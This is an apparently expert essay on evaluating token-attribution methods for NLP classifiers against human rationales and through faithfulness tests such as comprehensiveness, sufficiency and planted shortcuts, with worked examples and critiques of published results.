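Annotators mark whole words, but a model may split a rare word into several pieces. Suppose an annotator marks "acting" and "superb" in the review "The plot is thin but the acting is superb", and a model splits "superb" into "super" and "b". Two attribution methods give the scores below, and both score every other word less than 0.10. The last three rows give average precision (AP) when a word's score is the maximum, sum or mean of its pieces' scores.

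| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| "super" | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| "b" | 0.20 | −0.20 |
| "acting" | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| "but" | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| AP with the maximum | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| AP with the sum | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| AP with the mean | 0.83 | 0.83 |

Method B wins with the maximum, A wins with the sum, and the mean gives a tie.

Summing the scores of a word's pieces suits Integrated Gradients and SHAP, because their scores add up to a change in the output and the sum is the word's share of that change. Gradient length has no such property, so summing it favours words that the model splits into many pieces. In hate speech data, where annotators often mark slurs and odd spellings, this could raise a method's score by accident. Taking the mean can give a word a low score when only one of its pieces is important. Mihaila takes the maximum for all competing methods. This favours words with many pieces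 less than summing does, but the largest of four noisy scores still tends to exceed a single noisy score.

In 2023, Kamp and colleagues used DistilBERT rather than the larger RoBERTa because RoBERTa's attributions took much longer to compute and were harder to line up with the annotated words.

### Negative scores and tokens nobody marked

BERT and similar models add a classification token at the start of a text and separators between its parts. These tokens receive attribution scores, but no annotator saw them. The attribution used throughout for the review has an AP of 0.83. If a separator stayed in the ranking and came first, AP would fall to 0.50, even though the words were still in the same order. Leaving these tokens in lowers the AP only of methods that score them highly, so it can change which method wins.

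Negative scores can have the same effect. If "thin" had the largest absolute score but a negative sign, ranking by absolute value would lower AP to 0.50, while ranking by signed value would leave it at 0.83. Signed values fit most rationales better because annotators marked evidence for the label. Mihaila removes negative scores before selecting the top words, so a method with many negative scores may highlight fewer words than other methods.

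e-SNLI has no separate labels for punctuation, so Kamp and colleagues gave every punctuation mark a human score of zero. This counts against the three methods that tend to rank punctuation highly: Integrated Gradients, Gradient×Input (the gradient multiplied by the token's embedding) and Integrated Gradients multiplied by the input once more. The penalty is arguably fair, since few people would have marked a full stop, but e-SNLI has no annotations to confirm that.

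### The predicted label or the correct one

In the 2023 study, the annotators justified the correct label, but the attributions explained the label the model predicted. The model's F1 score was 0.89 on three classes of equal size, so for roughly one text in nine, the attribution and the human marks concerned different labels.

This mismatch affects some methods more than others. In a model with two classes, the probabilities add up to 1, so switching from one label to the other flips the sign of every Integrated Gradients score and reverses the ranking. For the review, this would lower AP from 0.83 to 0.18. The length of the gradient is the same for both labels, so a ranking based on it wouldn't change. A comparison that includes many wrong predictions could favour the plain gradient for this reason alone.

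Evaluators can avoid the mismatch by dropping the texts that the model got wrong, as Mihaila does, or by explaining the correct label for every text. Dropping texts is fair to methods that explain the same model, but two models will then have different test sets. Explaining the correct label keeps every text, but for wrong predictions the scores show which words supported an answer that the model did not give.

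### Fixed cut-offs

Calculating token F1 requires choosing $k$, the number of words to highlight. For their deletion tests, DeYoung and colleagues set $k$ to the average length of the human rationales in each dataset. Their AUPRC results don't require a $k$. Mihaila uses the same idea for token F1, with $k = 3$ for SST-2, 15 for CoLA and 9 for HateXplain. Other researchers have picked quite different values. Kamp and colleagues list fixed values of 1 or 2 in a study of planted shortcuts, and 11, a quarter of the average text length, in Krishna and colleagues' comparison of methods.

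A cut-off set to the average number of highlighted tokens can be badly wrong for a single text. e-SNLI annotators highlighted four tokens on average, with a standard deviation of three. With $k = 4$, a perfect ranking gets an F1 of 0.40 on a text with one highlighted token and 0.73 on a text with seven.

Mihaila's results show how much the cut-off can matter. The competing methods had to highlight $k$ words, while Mihaila's own network, ExpNet, highlighted every word it gave a probability above 0.5. Mihaila adds up the counts over all texts before computing precision and recall, so recall divided by precision is the number of highlighted words per marked word. This ratio limits F1 because highlighting more words than were marked guarantees false positives, while highlighting fewer guarantees that some marked words are missed. The table compares ExpNet with the competitor that had the highest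 F1 on each dataset. GAE and Grad-CAM both use gradients, and GAE combines them with attention.

| Dataset and method | Words highlighted per marked word | F1 | Highest possible F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, GAE ($k=3$) | 0.8 | 0.350 | 0.89 |
| SST-2, ExpNet | 2.3 | 0.398 | 0.60 |
| CoLA, Grad-CAM ($k=15$) | 4.6 | 0.356 | 0.36 |
| CoLA, ExpNet | 2.0 | 0.468 | 0.66 |
| HateXplain, Grad-CAM ($k=9$) | 0.6 | 0.396 | 0.76 |
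| HateXplain, ExpNet | 1.0 | 0.473 | 0.99 |

Most CoLA sentences probably have fewer than 15 words, in which case Mihaila's rule highlights every word in them. The twelve named competitors have F1 scores between 0.323 and 0.356. LIME and SHAP have the lowest recall, at 0.88 and 0.90, probably because Mihaila removes their negative scores. Grad-CAM scored almost as high as any method could have with so many highlighted words. ExpNet's lead of 0.11 on CoLA is therefore no evidence that it ranks words better.

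The area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which needs no cut-off, ranks the methods differently. ExpNet comes first on SST-2, but some gradient-based methods do slightly better on CoLA and HateXplain. Mihaila attributes the difference to training, which rewarded ExpNet for choosing the right set of words and not for ordering them. On CoLA, the cut-offs seem to matter at least as much as the training. Mihaila also pools the tokens from all texts before computing AUROC, so a marked word in one text has to outscore the unmarked words in every other text too. A method whose scores are larger in some texts than in others can therefore get a lower AUROC, even if it orders the words within each text perfectly.

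Setting $k$ to the number of human marks in each text ensures that a method highlights neither too much nor too little. Precision, recall and F1 are then equal, and a perfect ranking scores 1. But because $k$ comes from the human marks, the score measures only how well a method ranks, not how well it decides how much to highlight. A tool that shows explanations to users has to make that decision without human marks.

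### Letting the scores set the cut-off

Kamp and colleagues tried to derive $k$ from the attribution scores themselves. To compare cut-offs, they introduced a metric called agreement@k. Take $m$ methods, each with its own set of top tokens $\mathrm{top}_j$. The relevance of a token $w$ is the share of methods that selected it,

$$r(w) = \frac{1}{m}\,\#\{\,j : w \in \mathrm{top}_j\,\}$$

and agreement@k is the average relevance of all tokens that at least one method selected:

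$$\text{agreement@}k = \frac{\sum_w r(w)}{\#\{w : r(w) > 0\}}$$

Tokens that no method selected don't count, because otherwise the methods would score well just for leaving out the same words, such as "the". For two methods, the metric equals $(1 + \mathrm{IoU})/2$, where IoU is the intersection over union of the two sets of selected tokens. The metric ranges from 0.5 for no shared tokens to 1 for identical sets, so a value of 0.61 corresponds to an IoU of only 0.22.

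The score also depends on the length of the text. If two methods each pick four tokens at random, their expected agreement is 0.68 in an 8-token text and 0.53 in a 40-token text.

In an experiment on e-SNLI, Kamp and colleagues trained DistilBERT ten times and kept the model whose attributions differed least from those of the other nine. They compared the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients, a version of each multiplied by the input, LIME and Partition SHAP, a form of SHAP that works on groups of tokens. The human reference score for each token was the fraction of the three annotators who marked it.

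With a fixed $k$, LIME and Partition SHAP agreed with each other most, especially when $k$ was small. Every pair that included Integrated Gradients or Gradient×Input was in the lowest-agreement group. LIME, Partition SHAP and the plain gradient also agreed best with the human annotations. The paper ranks these three inconsistently, with the perturbation methods above the gradient methods in one sentence and the plain gradient above the perturbation methods in the next. Perturbation methods matched the annotations better at small values of $k$, while gradient methods needed larger ones, so a single fixed $k$ favours one family or the other.

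Their alternative selects peaks, which are tokens that score higher than both neighbours and above the text's average, and sets $k$ to the number of peaks. In the review, the average score is 0.11. "But" (0.18) and "acting" (0.15) are peaks, and so is "superb" (0.40) if the last word has to beat only its left neighbour. The rule selects these three words, including both marked ones, for an F1 of 0.80. It can never select two words in a row, so it will always miss part of a marked phrase.

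The rule selected an average of 4.5 tokens for Partition SHAP and 7.3 for Integrated Gradients, while humans selected an average of four. The table shows the increase in agreement with the other methods when peaks replace a fixed $k$.

| | $k=1$ | $k=2$ | $k=3$ | $k=4$ | $k=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient×Input | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

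These gains are in agreement between methods and don't show that either method agrees more with human annotations. The larger gains also come from comparisons with very small values of $k$, and agreement usually rises when methods select more tokens. Little of the gain remains at $k = 4$, the human average. The rule is mainly useful for suggesting a plausible number of words when nobody has annotated the data.

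Even that number may depend little on the text. If scores were pure noise with a symmetric distribution, a token with two neighbours would be an above-average peak 7 times in 24. A text of 24 tokens would have six or seven such peaks, about as many as the rule found for Gradient×Input (6.8) and Integrated Gradients (7.3).

In a 2024 follow-up, Kamp and colleagues shuffled each method's scores within a text, applied the peak rule to the original and shuffled versions, and measured how well the two agreed. Integrated Gradients agreed slightly more with its own shuffled scores (0.60) than with the other methods (0.58 to 0.59). In some comparisons, Gradient×Input also agreed no more with another method than with its own shuffled scores. Kamp and colleagues called both methods unreliable.

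The rule was partly at fault. Requiring a peak to exceed the average of only the positive scores lowered the average $k$ for Integrated Gradients from 7.3 to 3.5, and all six methods then agreed with one another more than with their shuffled scores. The plain gradient has no negative scores here, so its average $k$ stayed at 4.6. The method that highlighted the most tokens changed from Integrated Gradients to the plain gradient.

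### Phrases instead of words

In the 2024 study, Kamp and colleagues also tested whether methods that pick different words at least pick the same phrases. They used a parser to divide each text into short phrases, about 15 for 24 tokens, and counted a phrase as selected if it contained at least one selected token. With the original peak rule, average agreement between methods was 0.61 for tokens and 0.69 for phrases. Random selections gave 0.54 and 0.57, so agreement appeared to exceed chance by more for phrases than for tokens.

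However, those random selections were only as dense as selections with a fixed $k$ of 4, while the peak rule often selects more. The shuffled scores are a better baseline because they go through the same peak rule. Averaged over the six methods, this baseline is 0.58 for tokens and 0.66 for phrases. The methods beat it by about 0.03 in both cases, so the apparent advantage of phrases comes mostly from selecting more of the text.

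Counting phrases can also hide a difference that matters to people. Kamp and colleagues examined 1,963 two-word phrases, such as "the ships", that several methods had selected. The plain gradient picked the noun in 1,951 of them, and Gradient×Input picked the article in 899 of those. The two methods agree on these 899 when counted by phrase, but a person who had marked the noun would think only the plain gradient was right.

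Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, compared explanations that score single tokens, pairs of tokens or pairs of phrases. Phrase pairs contain the most tokens, so comparing the same number of top items from each kind would give them more chances to include a marked word. To avoid this, they counted how many different tokens the top phrase pairs covered in each text and allowed the other explanations the same number of tokens.

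Sun and colleagues tested BERT and BART on SNLI and FEVER. Explanations based on pairs of tokens or phrases agreed with the human annotations better than single-token scores, which often did worse than a random baseline. Some of this difference may come from how they built the reference. They collected the tokens from pairs that people had linked across the two texts, and a method that selects linked phrases produces similar output. The result supports phrase explanations for tasks that compare two texts, but it doesn't show that single-token scores would do worse against ordinary highlights.

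### Scores below random

Some published scores look respectable until a random ordering appears beside them. DeYoung and colleagues report AUPRC for three kinds of token score and, as a baseline, the average of ten runs with random scores:

| Dataset | Random | Attention | Gradient | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | 0.014 | 0.506 | 0.016 | 0.014 |
| BoolQ | 0.074 | 0.525 | 0.072 | 0.073 |
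| Movie Reviews | 0.259 | 0.417 | 0.385 | 0.280 |
| FEVER | 0.244 | 0.235 | 0.232 | 0.291 |
| MultiRC | 0.186 | 0.244 | 0.224 | 0.208 |
| CoS-E | 0.594 | 0.606 | 0.585 | 0.544 |
| e-SNLI | 0.357 | 0.395 | 0.416 | 0.513 |

LIME scores higher on CoS-E (0.544) than on e-SNLI (0.513), but it scores below random on CoS-E and well above random on e-SNLI. The gradient beats LIME on four datasets and loses on three. The gradient also scores below random on three datasets, including CoS-E.

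The model for CoS-E answered only 48.7% of the questions correctly. If the attributions explain its predicted answers, more than half of them explain an answer that the human marks don't support. This would hurt any method's score, so CoS-E is poorly suited to deciding which method is best.

CoS-E's published random score, 0.594, also reflects a choice that the paper doesn't explain. The dataset has 28 tokens per example, with about seven marked. A random order of all 28 would score 0.30 to 0.34, depending on how the software joins the points of the curve, but a random order of 14 tokens with the same seven marked would score 0.57 to 0.61. The evaluation therefore appears to have ranked only about half of the tokens, perhaps the question without its answer options. The e-SNLI baseline has no such gap between the published and expected scores.

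Attention's AUPRC scores on Evidence Inference and BoolQ, the two datasets with the longest documents, look wrong. A method that gives every token the same score gets an AUPRC of $(1+s)/2$ if the software joins the points of the precision-recall curve with straight lines, where $s$ is the share of marked tokens. In Evidence Inference, $s$ is about 0.013, so the formula gives 0.507, and the published score is 0.506. For BoolQ, the formula gives about 0.53, and the published score is 0.525. Ties are a likely explanation, because attention spread over thousands of tokens may leave most of them with equal or nearly equal weights. DeYoung and colleagues concluded that attention agrees better with human rationales than the other two methods. It comes first on five of the seven datasets, but on only three of the five that remain when Evidence Inference and BoolQ are excluded.

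### One system, two verdicts

*Disagreeing Rationales* reports an even sharper reversal. It compares hate speech detection models trained with human rationales, using the models' attention weights as token scores. One system first learns to fill in hidden parts of the rationales and then learns to classify posts. In one version, the training rationales contained the tokens that a majority of annotators had marked, and in the other, every token that any annotator had marked.

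On HateXplain, the majority version had a higher AUPRC than the other version (0.745 against 0.239) but a lower intersection over union (0.141 against 0.495). Their token F1 scores were close, at 0.504 and 0.534.

The two metrics use different references. According to the paper's appendix, AUPRC compares the attention weights with the share of annotators who marked each token, while intersection over union uses a set of marked tokens. The main text describes AUPRC as if it also used a set. Neither the appendix nor the main text states whether the set for the second version of the model contains the majority's tokens or everyone's. If each version was scored against the kind of marks it was trained on, their scores aren't directly comparable.

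The intersection-over-union (IoU) figures also don't match their definition. The appendix defines the score as $2\,\mathrm{IoU}/(1+\mathrm{IoU})$, which equals token F1, so a system could not get 0.141 on one and 0.504 on the other. The main text mentions a threshold of 50%, so the published figure is probably the share of highlights whose IoU with the reference exceeds 0.5, equivalent to a token F1 of 0.67. Many highlights from the majority version may fall just below this threshold, so a small improvement in overlap could raise the score sharply.

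The AUPRC of 0.239 is also strange, because a random order would get an AP of about 0.33 on a post of average length with the average number of marks. If the second version highlights about as many tokens as people marked, roughly half of its highlights are correct. In a post with 23 tokens and six marks, three marked tokens in the top six guarantee an AP of at least 0.30. The two results are hard to reconcile unless they come from different references or different token scores.

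Across the ten or so systems tested on HateXplain, AUPRC had a correlation of 0.01 with intersection over union and 0.50 with token F1. On the Portuguese dataset HateBRXplain, the correlations were 0.35 and 0.65. These figures are imprecise with so few systems, but they give no reason to expect the winner on one metric to win on another.

The paper also computes token scores from attention in two ways, using either the weights from the classification token or the average of the weights from all tokens. Averaging worked better on HateXplain, the classification token worked better on HateBRXplain, and the main results use the better option for each dataset. This is reasonable if the choice was made on validation data, but the scores are somewhat optimistic if it was made on the test set.

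### Gradients against perturbation

Researchers often want to know which family of methods comes closer to human judgement, and the literature gives conflicting answers. Kamp and colleagues point to two earlier studies in direct conflict. Attanasio and colleagues (2022), who explained Transformer models that detect misogyny, found that perturbation methods agreed better with human preferences than gradient methods. Atanasova and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, found the reverse tendency. Other comparisons add to the confusion:

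| Study | Task and model | Reference and metric | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atanasova and colleagues | text classification | human marks; mean average precision | gradient methods tend to win |
| Attanasio and colleagues | misogyny detection; Transformers | human preferences | perturbation methods win |
| Ding and Koehn | number and gender agreement; LSTM, QRNN, Transformer | cues and attractors; pass rate | SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients usually beat the plain gradient |
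| Kamp and colleagues | e-SNLI; DistilBERT | vote fractions; agreement@k | plain gradient, LIME and Partition SHAP beat Integrated Gradients |
| DeYoung and colleagues | seven datasets; LSTM, with BERT on five | human marks; AUPRC | gradient beats LIME on four datasets, loses on three |
| Mihaila | SST-2, CoLA, HateXplain; BERT | human marks; token F1 at fixed $k$ | LIME beats Integrated Gradients on SST-2, loses on the other two |
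| Sun and colleagues | SNLI, FEVER; BERT, BART | tokens from linked pairs; mean average precision | Integrated Gradients best on FEVER, and with attention on SNLI |

Some of the conflict comes from using one name for two methods. Kamp and colleagues contrast their result with that of Ding and Koehn, who found Integrated Gradients more plausible than the plain gradient. But Ding and Koehn multiplied the gradient by the embedding, while Kamp and colleagues' plain gradient leaves it unmultiplied. Ding and Koehn's version corresponds to what Kamp and colleagues call Gradient×Input, which also did badly in their study. On natural sentences, Ding and Koehn's LSTM did much better with the length of the gradient, which leaves out the embedding. The two studies still disagree about Integrated Gradients, but much less about the gradient.

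The references penalise different things. Ding and Koehn's pass rule ignores every word that is neither a cue nor an attractor, so giving a full stop a high score doesn't affect whether a method passes. On e-SNLI, a high-scoring full stop takes one of the top places and counts as an error. This would make Integrated Gradients look better in the first study than in the second even if it behaved identically in both.

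The task can change which method wins even when a single team keeps its procedure nearly constant. Mihaila used the same type of model and the same metric on all three datasets, and LIME led Integrated Gradients on SST-2 by 0.347 to 0.287 but trailed on HateXplain by 0.290 to 0.345. The ranking also reverses between datasets in DeYoung and colleagues' results. Gradient methods and perturbation methods are probably too broad as categories for either to be better in general.

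The table can't show how much each difference contributes, because the studies differ in several ways at once. A single team could measure this by saving one set of token scores and evaluating them with three merging rules, five values of $k$ and four metrics. This would add little time, since most of it goes to computing the attributions. A result is solid if the same method wins under nearly all the settings, but if the winner changes, the team should report which setting changed it.

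Most of these comparisons use models of about BERT's size. Sun and colleagues left out larger text generators because of the computing they require. Arras and colleagues included a larger Llama model in their agreement tests, and two methods ranked in the opposite order on that model and on GPT-2. Chat models are also harder to prepare for because their input contains instructions and formatting tokens that no annotator judged, and each token in a multi-token answer has its own attribution.

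### What to report

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions like these. They also suggest an order of checks for when two methods disagree. Confirm that both explain the same output and score the same units, then compare their baselines and their treatment of missing words, then measure how far each is from a more exact calculation of its own scores. Only if all of these match should a paper report that the methods really disagree. For a test against human annotations, readers also need to know how the scores and the marks were prepared. A useful report would include:

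- **Output.** Whether the scores explain the predicted or the correct label, how often the two differ, and what happened to those texts.
- **Attribution settings.** The baseline or the replacement for removed words, the number of samples, and whether the gradient was multiplied by the input.
- **Tokens.** The rule for merging word pieces, the treatment of negative scores, and which special tokens, punctuation marks and parts of the prompt stayed in the ranking. The average number of ranked tokens lets readers check the chance level.
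- **Reference.** Whether each metric uses majority marks, everyone's marks or vote fractions, and what a blank means. All the systems in a comparison should face the same reference.
- **Cut-off.** The value of $k$, the data it came from, and the number of words each method actually highlighted. Results for several values show whether the winner depends on it.
- **Metric.** The formula and the software version, the treatment of ties, and whether the score is an average over texts or comes from pooled tokens.
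- **Limits.** The score of each method's own shuffled token scores after the same preparation, and the highest score that any ranking could have reached.
- **Uncertainty.** The average difference between two methods on the same texts, with a confidence interval, and the number of trained models behind it.
- **Several metrics.** Sarpong and Commey cite evidence that a method ranked first by one metric is often last by another, and advise authors to report such disagreements.
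- **Token scores.** The unmerged scores in a file, so that anyone who prefers other settings can apply them.

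## Whether agreement with people shows what the model used

Even a carefully reported score only measures how well a heatmap agrees with people, who marked the words that justify a label. Nobody asked them which words a particular model relied on, and they could not have known. A heatmap can therefore correctly identify the words the model used and still score badly.

Suppose again that a classifier labels "The plot is thin but the acting is superb 9 / 10" positive because of the rating. A faithful attribution would rank the three rating tokens first. If "superb" and "acting" came fourth and fifth, average precision (AP) against the human marks would be $(1/4 + 2/5)/2 = 0.325$. A random order of the twelve tokens would score 0.326 on average. An attribution that wrongly put "superb" and "acting" first would score 1.0.

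### The objection and the replies

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful to the model, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. For similar reasons, they say, annotators cannot supply the correct explanations. They also want faithfulness tests to avoid human-provided labels, because an explanation method should work as well on a model's mistakes as on its correct answers.

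Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, make a similar point with X-rays. A doctor and a model can reach the same correct diagnosis, the doctor from medical signs and the model from a watermark that a cancer centre adds to its images. They also question the case for SmoothGrad, whose heatmaps are less noisy than the plain gradient's, because it is unclear why a correct heatmap should be smooth.

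One reply is that plausibility has its own uses. Jacovi and Goldberg accept that plausibility and faithfulness serve different purposes, and Bastings and colleagues note that plausible highlights may help people annotate text. Someone looking for evidence in a long document benefits from a highlight on the right passage, however the model produced it.

However, an explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine heatmaps that highlight random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions because the nicer-looking explanations would come with the correct answers, but none of the heatmaps would reflect how the model reached its output.

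The other reply is that agreement tells us something about a model when we already know which words it used. DeYoung and colleagues tested models in which one part selects some of the text and another classifies the text from that selection alone. They treat the selections as faithful by construction, so they measure only their agreement with people. On Movie Reviews, one such model, trained without human marks, had a classification F1 of 0.920, but its selections had a token F1 of only 0.322 against the annotators' marks. The model could evidently classify reviews well from words that often differed from the annotators' choices. Jacovi and Goldberg would still want a test of the claim that such a model is interpretable by design, because a selection can carry information about words left out of it. In Camburu and colleagues' example, selecting "very" signals that "good" follows.

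### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

For ordinary models, DeYoung and colleagues check whether the highlighted words affect the output. Let $m(x)_j$ be the probability that the model gives its predicted class $j$ for text $x$, and let $r$ be the highlighted words. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

Comprehensiveness is the drop in probability when the highlighted words are deleted, and should be large. Sufficiency is the drop when only those words remain, and should be close to zero.

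Suppose the classifier gives the review with the rating a 0.97 probability of being positive. The other probabilities below are also invented.

| Highlighted words | Probability without them | Probability with only them | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "acting", "superb" | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.37 |
| "9", "/", "10" | 0.45 | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.01 |

The rating does better on both measures, although it shares no words with the human annotation. For methods that score every token, DeYoung and colleagues repeat the calculation with the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens and average the results.

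The known weakness of these tests is that deleting words creates unnatural inputs. Without "acting" and "superb", the review reads "The plot is thin but the is 9 / 10". The model saw few such texts in training, so its output may change because the sentence is broken rather than because the evidence is missing.

Deletion also gives misleading results when evidence is repeated. Zhou and colleagues consider a model that gives the same answer if either of two features is present. When both are present, removing one doesn't change the answer, so that feature wrongly appears useless.

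Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, randomly set some of the numbers in each token's embedding to zero instead of deleting whole tokens. To test comprehensiveness, they zero more numbers for tokens with high attribution scores, and to test sufficiency, they zero more for tokens with low scores. Their method uses the differences between scores, whereas ordinary deletion treats all the highlighted tokens alike.

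To compare the two forms, Zhao and Aletras counted how often each metric rated a real attribution as more faithful than random scores. Across five attribution methods and four datasets, the average rose from 0.394 to 0.529 for comprehensiveness and from 0.349 to 0.462 for sufficiency. Chance would give 0.5, so these results are poor even after the improvement. Ties may explain some of them, because negative changes are set to zero, which can give both attributions the same score, and the formula appears to count a tie as a failure. The comparison also assumes that real attributions are usually more faithful than random ones, which is part of what a faithfulness test is meant to check.

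Retraining is another way to deal with unnatural inputs. In *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021), the researchers masked the 10% of tokens that the attribution ranked highest throughout a dataset, trained a new model on the masked texts, and repeated this with larger shares. If the attribution is faithful, accuracy should fall faster than when random tokens are masked. They also recalculated the attribution after each round, because a model may rely on different tokens once the first ones are masked. In "The movie is great. I really liked it", it may rely on "great" at first and on "liked" once "great" is masked, and the recalculated scores can reflect that.

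On eight datasets with an LSTM and RoBERTa, Madsen and colleagues found no method that was consistently the most faithful. Integrated Gradients took about fifty times as much computation as the plain gradient and was rarely worth the extra computation. However, their test retrains the model, and Zhou and colleagues point out that the new model may reach the same accuracy by using different words. The test would then count against an attribution that was correct for the original model.

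### Attention and LIME on film reviews

Deletion tests and agreement with the human marks can favour different methods for the same model. DeYoung and colleagues' results for Movie Reviews are an example, with agreement measured by AUPRC.

| Token scores | AUPRC | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
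| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

The three methods rank in opposite orders on comprehensiveness and AUPRC. DeYoung and colleagues take the results across their datasets as support for earlier findings that attention may be plausible without being faithful. For these reviews, "less faithful" seems more accurate, because attention still has more than twice the comprehensiveness of random scores and almost the same sufficiency as LIME. Jacovi and Goldberg recommend this kind of graded judgement because they expect every method to fail on some inputs.

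LIME has the highest comprehensiveness on six of the seven datasets, but the test may favour it because LIME also works by removing words. On CoS-E, it has the highest comprehensiveness (0.223) but a lower AUPRC than random scores. On e-SNLI, it ranks first on both measures, so the two don't always conflict.

### Human marks under the same tests

If human marks were a good guide to what models use, they should do well on deletion tests. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) checked this with logistic regression, random forests, an LSTM and RoBERTa on six datasets: film reviews from SST and Movie Reviews, personal attacks on Wikipedia (WikiAttack), MultiRC, FEVER and e-SNLI. The paper defines sufficiency as 1 minus the drop in probability, so higher is better for both sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

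For RoBERTa, the most accurate model, the human marks had a comprehensiveness of only about 0.3 to 0.5. Their sufficiency was 0.77 on e-SNLI and 0.85 on MultiRC. On five of the six datasets, the marks were less sufficient for RoBERTa than for logistic regression or random forests. These differences come from the models, since each was tested on the same marked words.

Human annotations can score low for several reasons. One FEVER claim was that the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997. The annotator marked the release date but not the album's title, and sufficiency was 0.005. In a Wikipedia comment with two insults, the annotator missed the second, so deleting the first barely changed the prediction and comprehensiveness was 0.001. In an e-SNLI pair, the annotator sensibly marked "sits" and "laying" as the contradiction, but sufficiency was 0.002 because the model had not learned that the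 two words conflict.

A high score can be just as misleading. WikiAttack's annotators marked nothing in harmless comments, and in one case this empty rationale had a sufficiency of 0.971. The model predicted "no attack" even when it saw no text at all. Carton and colleagues correct for this by comparing each rationale with an empty one:

$$\text{normalised sufficiency} = \frac{S(r) - S(\varnothing)}{1 - S(\varnothing)}$$

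where $S(r)$ is the sufficiency of the rationale and $S(\varnothing)$ that of an empty text. For the harmless comment, the two are equal, so the corrected score is 0.

A drop in probability does not always mean worse predictions. On MultiRC, RoBERTa answered more questions correctly from the marked sentences alone than from the full passages, even though sufficiency was 0.85, but on e-SNLI, accuracy fell significantly. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness also kept changing during training after accuracy had settled, so two equally accurate versions of a model could give the same marks noticeably different scores. Carton and colleagues conclude that human rationales "may not be simply treated as gold standard".

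Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, asked what sufficiency measures. They returned to the original definition, where a value near zero is good. In one of their examples, "One of the greatest family-oriented, fantasy-adventure movies ever", the model gave "positive" a probability of 0.6 for the full sentence and 0.8 for the marked words alone, "the greatest family-oriented", so sufficiency was −0.2. Both inputs contained the marked words, so the difference came from the rest of the sentence. Kamp and colleagues therefore prefer the name "contextual impact".

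They expected models to do best on texts with a low contextual impact, where the marked words seem to contain all the necessary information, but found little sign of this with four models and six datasets. Predictions were usually better for the 10% of texts with the highest impact than for the 10% with the lowest. The way impact is calculated may partly explain this. Their example uses the probability of the correct label. If a two-class model gets a text wrong, that probability is below 0.5, so the impact cannot exceed 0.5, whereas it can approach 1 if the model gets the text right.

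Sufficiency can still help compare two highlights of the same text for the same model, but a single value is a poor measure of how much information the marked words contain.

### Planted evidence

Researchers can avoid both human judgement and deletion by deciding in advance which words a model will use. Bastings and colleagues did this with two sets of film reviews (SST-2 and IMDb) and a set of Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. They copied some texts, inserted made-up tokens at random positions in the copies, and set each copy's label according to those tokens. Adding the copies made each dataset 20% larger.

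"Will You Find These Shortcuts?" tests three kinds of shortcut. In the simplest, a single token determines the label. In the second, that token determines the label only if another special token is present. In the third, the order of two tokens determines the label. The paper also adds one of the two tokens to some ordinary texts without changing the label, so that the model doesn't learn to treat every special token as decisive.

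Two checks then establish that the model uses the shortcut. The model must be almost perfect on new texts that all contain the shortcut, and the same type of model trained on the original data must do no better than chance on those texts. The models trained with shortcuts scored at least 99.7%, and those trained on the original data scored 50%, so only the planted tokens could explain the success.

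The score is precision, the share of the top one or two tokens that were planted. The ranges below cover the three datasets. For Integrated Gradients and LIME, they come from settings that did comparatively well.

| Model and method | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, gradient length | 0.99 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.96–1.00 |
| BERT, Gradient×Input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–0.58 | 0.31–0.50 |
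| BERT, Integrated Gradients | 0.69–0.99 | 0.50–0.62 | 0.47–0.71 |
| BERT, LIME | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 0.71–0.78 |
| LSTM, gradient length | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.54 | 0.51–0.56 |
| LSTM, Gradient×Input | 1.00 | 0.35–0.76 | 0.81–0.92 |
| LSTM, Integrated Gradients | 1.00 | 0.71–0.87 | 0.71–0.79 |
| LSTM, LIME | 1.00 | 0.66–0.85 | 0.66–0.85 |

For BERT, the length of the gradient beat the more elaborate methods, with a precision of at least 0.99 in seven of the nine combinations of dataset and shortcut. Averaging the gradient's values instead of taking its length reduced precision to between 0.34 and 0.46. The length was much less reliable for the LSTM. On the Wikipedia comments with the token in context, finding both planted tokens required going 26 tokens down the LSTM's ranking on average, compared with 2 for BERT.

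A perfect result on an easy shortcut can also be misleading. For the LSTM, Gradient×Input always found the shortcut when it was a single token, but its precision fell to 0.35 on the longer film reviews when the token counted only if a second token was also present. All these results come from one training run per model, so small differences between methods mean little.

Zhou and colleagues also made the original words useless for predicting the label, by assigning labels to 12,000 beer reviews at random. They then changed every article to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. A model that did not use the articles would have an expected accuracy of at most 50%. Their LSTM with attention exceeded 97%, so it must have used the articles.

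The attention weights hardly showed this. Articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention (10.3% on average over eleven training runs). One likely reason is that the LSTM combines each word with its neighbours before the attention layer, so the model can get information about "the" from the position of the next word. DeYoung and colleagues suggest that this kind of mixing explains why attention is generally unfaithful.

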